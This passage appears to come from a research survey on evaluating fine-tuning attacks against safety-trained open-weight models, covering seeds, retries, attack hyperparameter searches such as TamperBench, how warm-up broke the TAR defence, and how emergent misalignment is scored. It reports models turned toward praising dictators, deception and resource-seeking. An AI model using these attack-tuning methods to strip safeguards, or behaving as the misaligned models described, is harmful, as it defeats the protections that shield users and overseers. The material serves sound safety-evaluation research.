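RepNoise is safer than BECON with seed 1, which the paper used for its main results, but less safe with the other seeds. RepNoise reached a score of about 43 only after 50 epochs with seed 1, but within 20 epochs with seed 2. The seed seems to have affected how soon the defence failed more than how harmful the model was in the end. The paper reran only two of the four attacks in which RepNoise had done better than BECON, and none of those in which BECON had done better.

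The data generally suggest that the choice of seed matters most near the dataset size where the behaviour flips, although most of the evidence comes from three seeds per setting. An evaluator can therefore use one or two seeds to find that size roughly, then do most of the runs at sizes around it.

### How many runs

If one run succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent runs succeeds is

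1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each run succeeds independently with probability p = 0.2, an attacker who makes five runs has a probability of 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67, of succeeding at least once.

The same reasoning applies when every run fails. If the true success rate were 45%, five runs would all fail about 5% of the time, since 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05. Five failures therefore rule out only success rates above about 45% at 95% confidence. If all n runs fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

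| Runs | Chance of at least one success if p = 0.2 | Chance of at least one success if p = 0.05 | Highest p still possible after no successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49% | 14% | 63% |
| 5 | 67% | 23% | 45% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% | 26% |
| 20 | 99% | 64% | 14% |
| 59 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 5% |

Ruling out a success rate of 5% takes 59 failures in a row. A common shortcut, the rule of three, puts the upper limit on the success rate at 3 ÷ n after n runs that all fail. It is accurate when n is large, but for five runs it gives 60% instead of 45%. These limits apply only to the configuration the evaluator ran.

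A few runs with mixed results also give only a rough estimate of an attack's success rate. Four successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 28% to 99%. If the flip count requires 80% of seeds to succeed, an attack with a true rate of 80% will fall short in about one five-run test in four, and an attack with a true rate of 50% will pass in about one in five. Evaluators should therefore report the number of successes and runs alongside the flip count.

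### Median, quantile or worst run

The median suits questions about an ordinary customer, who trains once and uses whatever model results. It describes a typical run, and one outlier hardly affects it.

An average over seeds can differ from every run's result. RepNoise averaged 32.3 over three seeds in the 20-epoch attack, but the individual runs scored 15.7, 36.9 and 44.4. *Below the Noise Floor* (2026), a paper on training small models to imitate larger ones, found that results fell into two groups, with some seeds collapsing and others doing well. Plotting or listing every run shows these differences, which an average hides. The paper also warns that three seeds are too few to estimate how often a collapse happens, and cites advice to use at least ten.

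For an attacker who can retry, a quantile is more useful. If the attacker can afford k runs and wants a probability s that at least one works, each run needs a success rate of

q = 1 − (1 − s)^(1/k)

An attacker who makes five runs has an even chance of at least one success if each run succeeds 13% of the time, and a 90% chance if each succeeds 37% of the time. With 20 runs, the required rates fall to 3% and 11%. Once the evaluator has decided how many attempts to allow, they can use this formula to set q, the required share in the flip count. Testing a low q takes many runs, since five or ten can't distinguish a rate of 3% from zero.

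When the worst case matters most, the evaluator should report the worst run and the number of runs. Suppose harmfulness across seeds is normally distributed with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.10. With a threshold of 0.6, the worst of three runs would count as a flip about 19% of the time, and the worst of 20 runs about 75% of the time. Two evaluators could reach opposite verdicts on the same model because one ran more seeds. Picking the best of many configurations adds a similar bias.

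### What a retry costs the attacker

An attacker who fails with 50 examples can shuffle them, start a new adapter and try again. The attack still uses 50 distinct examples. With a batch size of 10 and five epochs, each attempt takes 25 steps, so 20 attempts take 500 steps, as many as a single run in the revised TAR tests.

An attacker who has downloaded a model's weights can usually repeat the fine-tuning with different random seeds. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) points out that the attacker has complete control over the fine-tuning budget, and repeats earlier advice that few realistic threat models allow 100 iterations but not 1,000. Retrying is harder on a company's fine-tuning service, because the company can flag the account.

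Drawing new examples for each attempt can use more data than reusing the same ones, since five draws of 20 from a large collection can include up to 100 distinct examples. If only one draw flips the model, an attacker who had to find it by trial and error needed the larger collection, even though the successful run used only 20 examples. Evaluators should keep the examples fixed when they simulate retries, and draw new ones when they want to know whether a result depends on a particular dataset. In either case, they should report the collection size, the number of runs and the total number of steps across all runs.

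### Pairing seeds across models

To compare two models, an evaluator can attack both with the same sets of examples in the same orders. A lucky draw then helps the attack on both, and much of the luck disappears from the difference between them. The variance of that difference is

Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

so pairing helps when the two models' scores tend to rise and fall together. These invented harmfulness scores show how large the gain can be:

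| Model | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.552 |
| B | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.484 |
| Difference | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.068 |

Each model's scores have a standard deviation of about 0.11. Ignoring the pairing gives a standard error of 0.07 for the difference between the models, which is as large as the difference itself. With the pairing, the standard error is about 0.006, and model A is clearly more harmful. Counting only flips at a threshold of 0.5 would lose most of this information, since A flips three times and B twice.

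The test prompts should match as well. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, considers a programming test with 164 questions and models that get about half of them right. If the evaluator ignores which questions each model got right, two models need to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing them question by question and averaging over repeated answers reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

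Using the same seed number is not always enough to pair two attacks. Models of different sizes have adapter matrices of different shapes, so the same seed gives them different starting values. The order of the data may also differ if the training software uses the random numbers differently for each model. It is safer to save the chosen examples and their order in a file that both attacks use. If the two models have the same architecture, such as a model with and without a defence, the adapter starting values can match too.

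Pairing may not help if the same seed affects the models differently. In the 20-epoch comparison of RepNoise and BECON, the difference between the defences had a standard deviation of 16.5 points across the three seeds, compared with about 14.9 if the two sets of scores had been unrelated. Three seeds are too few to tell whether pairing helps there, but matching the seeds takes no extra compute.

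Comparing a model with itself is a useful check on the whole procedure. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test, in which two independent samples from an unchanged model should show no difference beyond noise. For a flip count, the evaluator would attack the same model with two separate sets of seeds. If one set gives a count of 20 and the other gives 40, a gap that large between two different models is no evidence that one is more resistant.

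## Tuning the attack before counting examples

Repeating an attack over seeds shows how much one configuration's results vary, but not whether the evaluator chose a good configuration. Using the same configuration for every model looks fair, because each model gets identical treatment. In practice it favours whichever models that configuration happens to suit least. These invented harmfulness scores come from attacks on two models with the same 50 examples:

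| Learning rate | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 0.0001 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| 0.0005 | 0.20 | 0.58 |

An evaluator who tried only the lowest rate would conclude that model B is far more resistant, and one who tried only the highest would conclude the opposite. With the best rate for each model, the scores are nearly equal, at 0.62 and 0.64. The problem is worse with defended models, because a defence may do no more than change which settings work. TAR withstood some attacks with little or no warm-up but failed against one with a longer warm-up, which a comparison using a single fixed schedule could have missed.

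Tuning the attack for each model removes the unfairness, but the result then depends on the search budget. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with two text classifiers, each trained with 50 random configurations. The simpler classifier had higher expected accuracy in searches of fewer than 10 trials, and the other, a neural network, did better in longer searches.

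The same can happen with attacks. Suppose one in three configurations flips model A and one in twenty flips model B. A search of five random trials would flip A 87% of the time and B only 23% of the time. With 40 trials, those rates rise to nearly 100% and 87%. Model B is harder to attack, but its advantage shrinks as the attacker runs more trials.

Unequal searches can still support some conclusions. If a defended model scores lower after 100 trials than the undefended model does after 20, more trials on the undefended model could only widen the gap. If the trial counts were reversed, the defended model's lower score could be due to the defence or to the shorter search.

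### How TamperBench tunes its attacks

*TamperBench*, by Hossain and colleagues, tunes each attack separately for each model. It covers nine attacks and 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, including defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Two of the attacks train on harmful examples, one with full fine-tuning and one with LoRA, and a third uses French translations of such examples. Three are forms of jailbreak-tuning, the method Murphy and colleagues studied. Two more train on harmless book text to imitate accidental damage. The ninth, an embedding attack, optimises a set of numbers that the model takes as input along with the prompt, without changing the weights.

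For each model and each of the eight fine-tuning attacks, a program called Optuna runs 40 trials. In each trial it picks settings, trains the model, and scores the result for harmfulness on StrongREJECT and for general ability on MMLU-Pro. Optuna uses Bayesian optimisation, which chooses promising settings based on the scores so far. Hossain and colleagues then discard every trial in which the model lost more than a tenth of its MMLU-Pro score and report the most harmful of the rest. The embedding attack runs with fixed settings because it takes several times as much computing as a fine-tuning attack. The eight searches on 21 models require 6,720 training runs in total.

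| Setting | Values in the search |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.000001 to 0.001, on a logarithmic scale |
| Training steps | 16, 64, 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 |
| Schedule | Constant or cosine decay |
| Prompt template | Plain, instruction and response, or generic chat |
| Adapter rank (LoRA attacks only) | 8, 16, 32 or 64 |
| Batch size | 16 |
| Optimizer | AdamW |
| Distinct examples | 1,350 |

The template is the standard text wrapped around each question and answer. Hossain and colleagues included it because earlier work had found that it can change how well an attack works.

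A LoRA attack has 144 possible combinations of steps, schedule, template and rank, even without counting the learning rate, so each search of forty trials leaves most combinations untried. That may not matter much if the learning rate and the number of steps have most of the effect on the result.

The search also optimizes only for harmfulness and applies the utility limit at the end. Optuna can therefore run many of its 40 trials near settings that ruin the model's general ability, and the limit excludes all of those trials. A search that accounted for general ability from the start might find stronger attacks within the limit.

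### What the tuned attacks achieved

For each of the 21 models, at least one attack scored above 0.74 within the utility limit. In an earlier version of the paper, the lowest worst-case score was 0.68. The main LoRA attack in that version used 64 harmful examples, the jailbreak-tuning data were 2% harmful, and no run could exceed 512 steps. The later version used 1,350 examples, made the jailbreak-tuning data entirely harmful, and allowed 1,024 steps. Several things changed at once, but the stronger attacks probably account for much of the increase.

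Jailbreak-tuning was usually the strongest attack in the earlier version, even when 98% of the training data was harmless. The embedding attack had a comparatively mild effect on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

Hossain and colleagues also compared base models with versions that had gone through post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and usually to refuse harmful ones. Post-training went with lower scores in the Qwen3 family and higher scores in the Llama family. The scores here are averages over the malicious attacks, graded by the small judge model:

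| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The gaps between the small models are large enough to take seriously. But at 8 billion weights the gaps are only 0.03, and each figure is an average of scores that were each the best of many noisy trials. Hossain and colleagues said similar gaps in the earlier version might not be statistically significant.

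### The weakened attack

The defence with the most favourable result was Booster, which trains a model so that one step of harmful fine-tuning gains as little as possible. It succeeded on Qwen3-8B against the weakened attack, which was limited to 64 steps and 2% harmful data.

Tuning also helped the Booster defence. Hossain and colleagues ran a 30-trial search over its settings and scored each version against the same weak-attack configuration, the one that had worked best on the undefended model. This repeats the fixed-configuration problem, since the best weak attack on the undefended model may not be the best one on the Booster model. A stricter test would freeze the defence and then run a new search for weak-attack settings against it.

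Even so, the weakened attack was worth running. Booster failed against the full-strength attack, so a benchmark with only full-strength attacks would not have shown the protection Booster gives against weaker ones.

### What TamperBench leaves out

*TamperBench* keeps the dataset at 1,350 examples, so it doesn't measure a flip count. Even a flip in one of its shortest runs would show only that 256 distinct examples are enough.

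The weakened attack comes closest to giving a small count of harmful examples. If it kept the usual dataset and batch size, the data contained 27 harmful examples, and 64 steps would have trained the model on about 20 of them. The attack brought the undefended Qwen3-8B to 0.56, so at a threshold of 0.5, about 20 harmful examples among roughly 1,000 harmless ones would count as enough to flip it. Nobody searched for a smaller number, so the minimum could be much lower.

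An evaluator who wants a flip count could run the same kind of search at several dataset sizes. The batch size would also have to vary, since ten examples can't fill a batch of 16.

The listed search ranges for the attacks also omit warm-up and seed. Hossain and colleagues write that their toolkit supports warm-up and describe it as one of the options that matter for effective attacks. Their search over settings for TAR-V, a variant of the TAR defence, varied warm-up from none to a fifth of the training run. The defence search could therefore benefit from warm-up, but the attack search could not.

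This omission matters most for TAR. On the small judge model, the public TAR model averaged 0.41 after malicious attacks, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. Some of that difference may come from resistance and some from the abilities TAR had already lost, but the search also did not include the 100-step warm-up that had broken TAR most reliably.

The toolkit builds on Hugging Face's training software, which by default uses no warm-up and a seed of 42. According to the paper, the toolkit logs every parameter that affects an attack's success. Before relying on a result, an evaluator should check both values in the log, then add warm-up to the search and set the seeds deliberately.

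### Attack strength as a function of trials

A single best score doesn't show how long the search took. *Show Your Work* recommends instead reporting a curve of the expected best score against the number of trials. The evaluator can calculate the whole curve from one search, without extra training.

Sort the scores of B trials from lowest to highest and call them x₁ to x_B. The expected best score of n trials is then about

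Σᵢ xᵢ × [(i/B)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ]

The term (i/B)ⁿ is the chance that n random picks from the list all rank i-th or lower. Subtracting the corresponding chance for rank i − 1 gives the chance that the best pick is xᵢ.

Suppose ten random trials on one model give these invented harmfulness scores:

0.05, 0.05, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28, 0.35, 0.44, 0.52, 0.63, 0.80

The two trials that broke the utility limit are scored 0.05, the same as the unattacked model, because the attacker used up a trial each time and gained nothing.

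For n = 2, the chance that the best pick is 0.80 is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The chance that it is 0.63 is 0.9² − 0.8² = 0.17, and so on down the list. Multiplying each score by its chance and adding the results gives 0.48. The second column of the table shows the same calculation for other values of n, and the third uses an alternative formula:

| Trials | *Show Your Work* formula | Unbiased formula |
|---|---|---|
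| 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

With a threshold of 0.6, this model would on average look safe after three trials and flipped after five. Two of the ten listed scores are above 0.6, so the chance that at least one of five trials flips the model is 67%.

The alternative comes from *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020), which proved that the original formula gives values that are too low on average. The original formula lets the same trial be picked more than once, so 35% of imagined ten-trial searches miss the score of 0.80. The unbiased formula doesn't allow repeats. In ordinary machine learning, the error makes a method look slightly worse than it is, but in an attack evaluation it makes the target model look safer.

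Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, compared the two formulas and still recommended the original. The unbiased version varied more from one set of trials to another and more often led to the wrong choice between two classifiers in their test. The formulas gave very similar curves when the search had 100 trials. Calculating both and using the higher value seems sensible when a safety claim rests on a short search.

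The curve also needs an error margin. A common method, the bootstrap, resamples the list many times to measure how much the result varies. Tang and colleagues found that it works badly here because resampling cannot produce a score higher than the best one already found. With 50 trials, its 95% intervals for the expected best of 20 contained the true value only about 70% of the time. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) derives bands that reach their stated coverage with a limited number of trials, and provides software to calculate them. It also recommends plotting the median best score rather than the mean.

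Both formulas assume that the trials are independent random draws, which doesn't hold for *TamperBench*, where Optuna chooses each configuration based on earlier results. An evaluator who uses such a search can plot the best score after each trial, but should repeat the whole search a few times to see how much that plot varies. A random search is less efficient but gives the full curve from a single search. Neither curve extends past the last trial, so 40 failed trials don't show whether another 40 would succeed.

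Equal numbers of trials don't guarantee a fair comparison. *Show Your Work* notes that years of experience have narrowed the search ranges for familiar methods, and that there may be no way to account for this. The ranges in *TamperBench* draw on published attacks, and a new kind of defence might fail only under settings outside those ranges. Reports should therefore give the search ranges as well as the number of trials. Of 50 language-processing papers from 2018 that *Show Your Work* checked, 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the ranges.

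### Why the best trial overstates the attack

Each trial's score depends on both how good the configuration is and how lucky the run was. Choosing the highest score selects for both, so the chosen configuration will usually score lower when it is run again.

Suppose 40 configurations all have an average harmfulness score of 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs. If each is run once, the highest score will be about 0.61 on average. With a threshold of 0.6, the evaluator would often report a flip even though every configuration averages well below the threshold. Averaging five seeds for each configuration lowers the expected highest score to about 0.55.

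*Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) proves that the highest of several noisy averages is, on average, never below the highest true value and usually above it. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this error grows with the number of configurations and shrinks with the number of seeds run for each. Searching more configurations therefore finds better attacks but also leads to larger overestimates of how well they work.

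How much this matters depends on where the luck came from. If a lucky data order produced a truly harmful model, the attacker can keep that model. Lucky scoring only makes a model appear more harmful than it is. Scoring the winning model again, with new answers and preferably new prompts, removes the scoring luck. Running the winning configuration again on new seeds shows whether it works reliably. These extra runs are necessary when the flip count is defined by a required share of successes.

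Some evidence suggests that scoring luck is a modest problem. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 small models in searches of 30 configurations. They compared choosing the best configuration on the test data used for the final score with choosing it on separate data. Choosing on the test data inflated the scores, but the average inflation was smaller than the standard deviation between repeated runs in 20 of the 24 comparisons they highlight. On the image tasks, the inflation was about half that standard deviation, and both methods often chose the same configuration. The ranking of models barely changed as long as every model was treated the same way.

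That is good news for an evaluator who only wants to rank models, but it helps less with a flip count, where a small inflation can push a score over the threshold. The four exceptions were all language models fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases, which is closer to an attack than training an image classifier from scratch. Both ways of choosing also used the same trained models, so the experiment gives little evidence about luck in training.

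Luck in training can be a larger problem if every trial uses the same seed. *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (2017) describes tests of a program that automatically tunes other algorithms. With one fixed seed, the program quickly found settings that did very well on that seed but poorly on others. Tuning on 10 or 100 seeds was slower but produced settings that worked better on other seeds. An attack search that uses seed 42 for every trial could likewise find settings that suit one particular data order.

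### A search in two stages

The usual remedy is to search widely with few seeds and then test the best configurations on seeds the search hasn't used. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls this two-stage approach a reasonable place to start, and much better than tuning in one stage or by hand. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) uses three rounds, with one seed for every configuration, three seeds for each of the best three, and ten seeds for the winner's published result.

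Suppose an evaluator wants a flip count and will test 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 examples. Two possible plans are:

| Plan | Search at each size | Finalists at each size | Runs per size | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 40 configurations × 5 seeds | None | 200 | 1,200 |
| Two stages | 20 configurations × 1 seed | 3 configurations × 10 new seeds | 50 | 300 |

In the earlier version of *TamperBench*, a 40-trial search took roughly three hours on one A100, a data-centre GPU. At that rate, the two-stage plan would take about 22 GPU-hours and the one-stage plan about 90. Larger models or longer runs would take more GPU-hours.

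The plan with fewer trials is more likely to miss an attack that works only with unusual settings. If 5% of configurations can flip the model, 20 random trials will miss all of them 36% of the time, compared with 13% for 40 trials. An adaptive search like Optuna's might reduce this risk, but the simple formula for the curve would no longer apply.

It can also drop a good configuration after one unlucky run. The next table shows how often a configuration would have no successes at all in the first stage:

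| Share of seeds that succeed | One run | Five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | Under 0.1% |
| 40% | 60% | 8% |
| 20% | 80% | 33% |

A single run per configuration is a tolerable filter if the flip count requires 80% of seeds to succeed, but a poor one if the required share is low, as it would be for an attacker who can retry many times. A configuration that works one time in five would meet a required share of 20%, but it would usually fail its single run and be dropped. Choosing finalists by score rather than by success or failure helps a little, since a near miss can still make the top three. If several configurations have similar scores, three finalists may be too few, and the evaluator could add more at ten runs each.

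The two-stage plan needs fewer runs and is also less likely to report a false flip. Suppose ten configurations at some size each flip the model with half of all seeds, the rest never do, and the evaluator requires at least four successes in five runs. Each of the ten has a 19% chance of meeting that requirement by luck, so the one-stage plan has an 87% chance of reporting a false flip at that size. In the two-stage plan, a finalist that flips the model with half of all seeds must succeed in at least eight of ten new runs, which happens about 5% of the time. With three such finalists, the chance of a false flip is about 16%. An evaluator using the one-stage plan could remove most of this disadvantage by running each size's winner on ten new seeds, which would add only 60 runs.

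Both plans search each dataset size separately, which can also make the count too high. If the search at 40 examples finds a strong configuration that the search at 20 never tried, the model may appear to need 40 examples when 20 would be enough. Before reporting a count of 40, the evaluator should run the winning configuration on 20 examples, using ten seeds with the same number of epochs and ten with the same number of steps.

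## Measuring changes of character rather than loss of refusal

Refusal is easy to test because an evaluator can ask for something harmful and see whether the model complies. Fine-tuning can also change how a model answers harmless questions. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code, and it began praising dictators and recommending crimes when asked about things unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment* and have since produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips on extreme sports. The apparent intent behind the data seems to matter too. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same insecure code as material for a security course.

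A model's character can change while it still refuses harmful requests, so an evaluator who tests only refusals could miss the change. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) made a model misaligned by training it on risky financial advice, but saw no strong change on StrongREJECT, the set of harmful requests used in *TamperBench*. Kaplan did see a change, though on only 35 requests. A model trained on bad medical advice refused 62% of them, while the same model trained on correct advice refused 79%.

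### Scoring a rare outcome

Most studies still score emergent misalignment much as Betley and colleagues did. Rao and colleagues, for example, asked eight open questions and sampled 50 answers to each at a temperature of 1. One question is about being ruler of the world, another asks for a way to make money quickly, and in another the user complains of being bored. A judge model gives each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for alignment with human values and one for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, above 50 for coherence.

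Rates of misaligned answers are usually much lower than rates of harmful answers in attacks on refusal. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples took GPT-3.5 Turbo from almost no harmful answers to mostly harmful ones, so almost any threshold would have led to the same conclusion. Betley and colleagues' model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. A threshold for emergent misalignment therefore has to be low. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) calls a model dangerous if more than 6% of its answers are misaligned.

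At a true rate of 6%, 400 independent answers give a 95% margin of about plus or minus 2.3 points. But answers to the same question aren't independent. In Kaplan's data, the correlation between different wordings of one question multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. A threefold increase would widen the margin here to about 4 points. An evaluator looking for the smallest dataset that reaches 6% could then hardly distinguish datasets with true rates from 2% to 10%.

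Kaplan also calculates that distinguishing a 0.4% rate from a 0.9% rate takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model. Kaplan argues that a test with eight questions has only eight independent units, because the units are the questions. Suppose a model gives misaligned answers 40% of the time on one question and 1% of the time on each of the other seven. Its overall rate is 5.9%, just under the 6% threshold. Sampling more answers would measure that rate more precisely, but replacing the one question could lower it to 1%.

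Researchers also differ in how they count incoherent answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 30 are incoherent and 5 are coherent but misaligned. Nghiem and colleagues leave incoherent answers out of the total, which gives a rate of 5 in 70, or 7.1%. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, report misaligned answers as a percentage of responses, which gives 5%. With a 6% threshold, the same answers would count as a flip under the first rule but not the second.

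The judge adds its own roughness. Nadaf found that the judge used only about ten different values for alignment, so the rate mostly depended on how often it chose one particular number. After training on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned. After training on the same code in an educational setting, 4.5% to 8.0% were, which is the reverse of the usual order. Nadaf therefore relied mainly on a smoother measure, the average of

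log p(misaligned answer) − log p(aligned answer)

over a fixed set of questions, each with one misaligned and one aligned answer written in advance. This measure registers small shifts that rarely show up in sampled answers. It has no natural threshold for a flip, however, and training on the educational code raised it as well.

Models with the same rate can also behave very differently. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) introduced EMERGE, a benchmark of 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets each and compared the EMERGE results with those from the standard eight questions. The two measures agreed fairly well on how much a model had changed overall, with a correlation of 0.84, but less well on which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of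 fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible increase. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced an average score of zero on the eight questions across all the models, yet it increased discrimination by 0.18.

The same attack on the same model could therefore give an evaluator a low flip count for deception and a high one for sycophancy. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many studies of this kind need stronger evidence before they can support decisions about deployment or regulation. According to Domingues and colleagues, Gupta's team also found that applying a different judge or threshold to the same answers shifts the rate substantially.

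EMERGE also measures general ability, for the same reason that attacks on refusal need a utility limit. Ministral-3-14B changed the most of the eight models, but it also lost 6.7 points of general ability, so part of its score may reflect lower ability rather than a change of character. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed. Domingues and colleagues suggest this is because their LoRA adapters reached the attention layers in only 16 of its 64 layers and left another pathway in the other 48 untouched, so the result may not mean that its character is unusually stable.

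### A recovery within 40 examples

Rao and colleagues also measured how quickly training on safe answers could undo the damage. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 financial questions, each with one risky and one safe answer. One experiment used the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones, and the other used safe, then risky, then safe. They ran both experiments with a rank-1 adapter (α = 256, learning rate 0.00002) and with a rank-32 adapter on more of the model (α = 64, learning rate 0.00001), so the two setups differed in more than rank.

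Misalignment rose soon after the risky answers began, then dropped sharply by step 5 of the safe phase, or 40 examples according to the paper. The model stayed aligned when the risky answers returned. Taken at face value, these results mean that the safe data removed the misalignment within 40 examples and then protected the model against thousands of risky ones.

The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. The model still recovered, but a second round of risky answers could now misalign it again. They saw similar trends with medical advice and concluded that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work had implied.

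The paper doesn't explain why length mattered so much. Forty long answers give the model more tokens to learn from than 40 short ones. The model may also have learned a longer, more careful style that the judge scored well, without much change in its inclinations. An evaluator comparing two datasets by number of examples should match the answer lengths, or at least report the number of tokens too.

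Even the figure of 40 examples is ambiguous. The paper gives a batch size of 2, so five steps would use only 10 examples, and reaching 40 would take 8 per step. The length of the phases also suggests about 8, since each lasted about 700 steps, and 6,000 examples would take 750 steps at 8 per step but 3,000 at 2 per step. Most likely, 2 is the batch size on each device, and gradient accumulation or extra devices raise the effective batch size to 8. A reader who took the stated batch size literally would report a recovery four times as fast. Forty is also only an upper limit, because Rao and colleagues saved the model every five steps and could not have seen an earlier recovery.

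### Training loss as a yardstick

The number of examples is easy to misread, so an evaluator might do better to report how well the model learned the bad data. This is usually measured by the training loss, the model's average error in predicting the training answers. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested how closely training loss tracks misalignment. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. Some schedules followed a cosine curve, with or without restarts and with 5, 30 or 80 warm-up steps out of about 300. Others raised and lowered the rate in repeated cycles.

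They hoped to find a run that had learned the financial advice as well as another but had stayed better behaved on other topics. They compared pairs of runs in which the better-aligned model also had the lower loss, and recorded the largest gap in alignment score, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Test questions | Number | Largest gap in alignment | Correlation of loss with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
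| Standard emergent misalignment questions | 24 | 16.1 | 0.83 |
| Questions about harmful topics | 24 | 14.4 | 0.44 |
| Questions about harmful topics | 320 | 1.5 | 0.84 |
| Ordinary user questions | 24 | 9.9 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary user questions | 200 | 4.1 | 0.51 |

The 24 standard questions are the usual eight in three formats. On these questions alone, one schedule seemed to beat another by 16 points, even with 100 sampled answers per question. With 320 questions about harmful topics, the largest gap was under 2 points, so most of the apparent benefit of a good schedule came from having too few questions. Runs with lower loss generally ended up less aligned.

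This result is consistent with that of Rao and colleagues, because they changed the answers in the dataset, while Zhang and colleagues kept the dataset fixed and changed the schedule. It differs from the results of attacks on TAR, a defended model, where a longer warm-up decided the outcome.

The correlation of 0.84 leaves about 30% of the variation in scores unexplained, and the correlation of 0.51 leaves about 74%. The schedules also used only two learning rates, 0.00001 and 0.00003, and runs with the same rate ended with similar losses. Much of the correlation may therefore arise because the higher rate produced both a lower loss and more misalignment.

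Even so, loss has an advantage over the number of examples when the model and dataset stay the same, because it reflects the combined effect of the learning rate, the number of steps, the batch size and any repetition. Two evaluators who reach the same loss with different settings have probably changed the model by about the same amount, even if one of them used five times as many examples. Loss also doesn't depend on a judge.

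Training loss predicts misalignment much less well across datasets. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned four models on seven datasets, with 1,000 examples per run and three seeds. They used four datasets to learn how training loss relates to misalignment, then tried to predict which saved models from the other three were above the 6% threshold. Training loss missed 47% of the dangerous models and wrongly flagged 16% of the safe ones. A monitor that tracked seven traits in the models' internal activations missed 1.8% and wrongly flagged 2%. Loss measures how well a model predicts the training answers, and a model can learn to predict harmless answers just as well as harmful ones.

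Loss can also mislead when the dataset is very small, which is where flip counts matter, because a very low loss may mean only that the model has memorised the answers. Measuring loss on similar examples left out of training would reduce this problem.

Loss also doesn't measure how varied the examples are. Nadaf found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four topics made a model more broadly misaligned. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found broad agreement between models on which examples are harmful, but the most influential examples differed between model families and sizes.

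To compare the two measures directly, researchers could train copies of a model on 50, 200 and 800 examples until each reached the same loss on held-out examples. If all three copies were equally misaligned, the number of examples would matter only through its effect on the loss. Otherwise, an evaluator would need both figures. Until this is tested, it is best to report both.

### Harmful examples in training and in the prompt

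Kaplan measured how the effect grows with the share of bad data. Each fine-tuning dataset had 6,000 medical questions, and Kaplan replaced between 1% and 100% of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. The main test had 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether the model would take more resources, access or influence than its task required. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of aligned answers compared with the same model trained only on correct advice. Qwen3.5-9B can reason in writing before it answers, so Kaplan tested it with this reasoning on and off.

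| Harmful examples out of 6,000 | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.0 | −4.7 | Not tested |
| 3,000 | −0.9 | −15.0 | Not tested |
| 4,500 | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 5,400 | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 6,000 | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

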